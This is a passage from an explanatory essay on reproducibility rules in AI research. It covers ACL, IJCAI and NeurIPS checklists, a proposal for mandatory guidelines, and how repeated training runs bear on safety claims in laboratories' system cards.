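Current conference rules focus on disclosure. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit language-processing papers, asks them to make clear whether a result comes from a single run, the best of several seeds or an average. It also asks them to report the computation used for all experiments and the outcomes of hyperparameter searches that stopped early. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Authors who did only one training run can therefore satisfy the checklist by saying so.

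The 2026 reproducibility checklist of IJCAI, an AI conference, covers how many values researchers tried for each training setting and how they chose the final one. This helps a reader judge whether a reported model was picked from many because it scored well by chance. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, and well-powered equivalence studies could be submitted as that type.

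Beyer and colleagues want conferences to go further by setting mandatory guidelines for each subfield and having reviewers reject papers that ignore them. They also propose that benchmarks include a small set for quick experiments and a full set for main claims, each labelled with what it can support. The same idea would work for training runs. A study could report a single-run result as exploratory, but it would need an interval calculated across runs to make a claim about a training recipe.

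Laboratories' system cards describe a model that people are about to use, so thorough tests of the released model matter more than repeated training. Such tests still have limits. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Repeated training runs become relevant when a laboratory credits a safety gain to a training method or assumes that the next model trained the same way will be equally safe.
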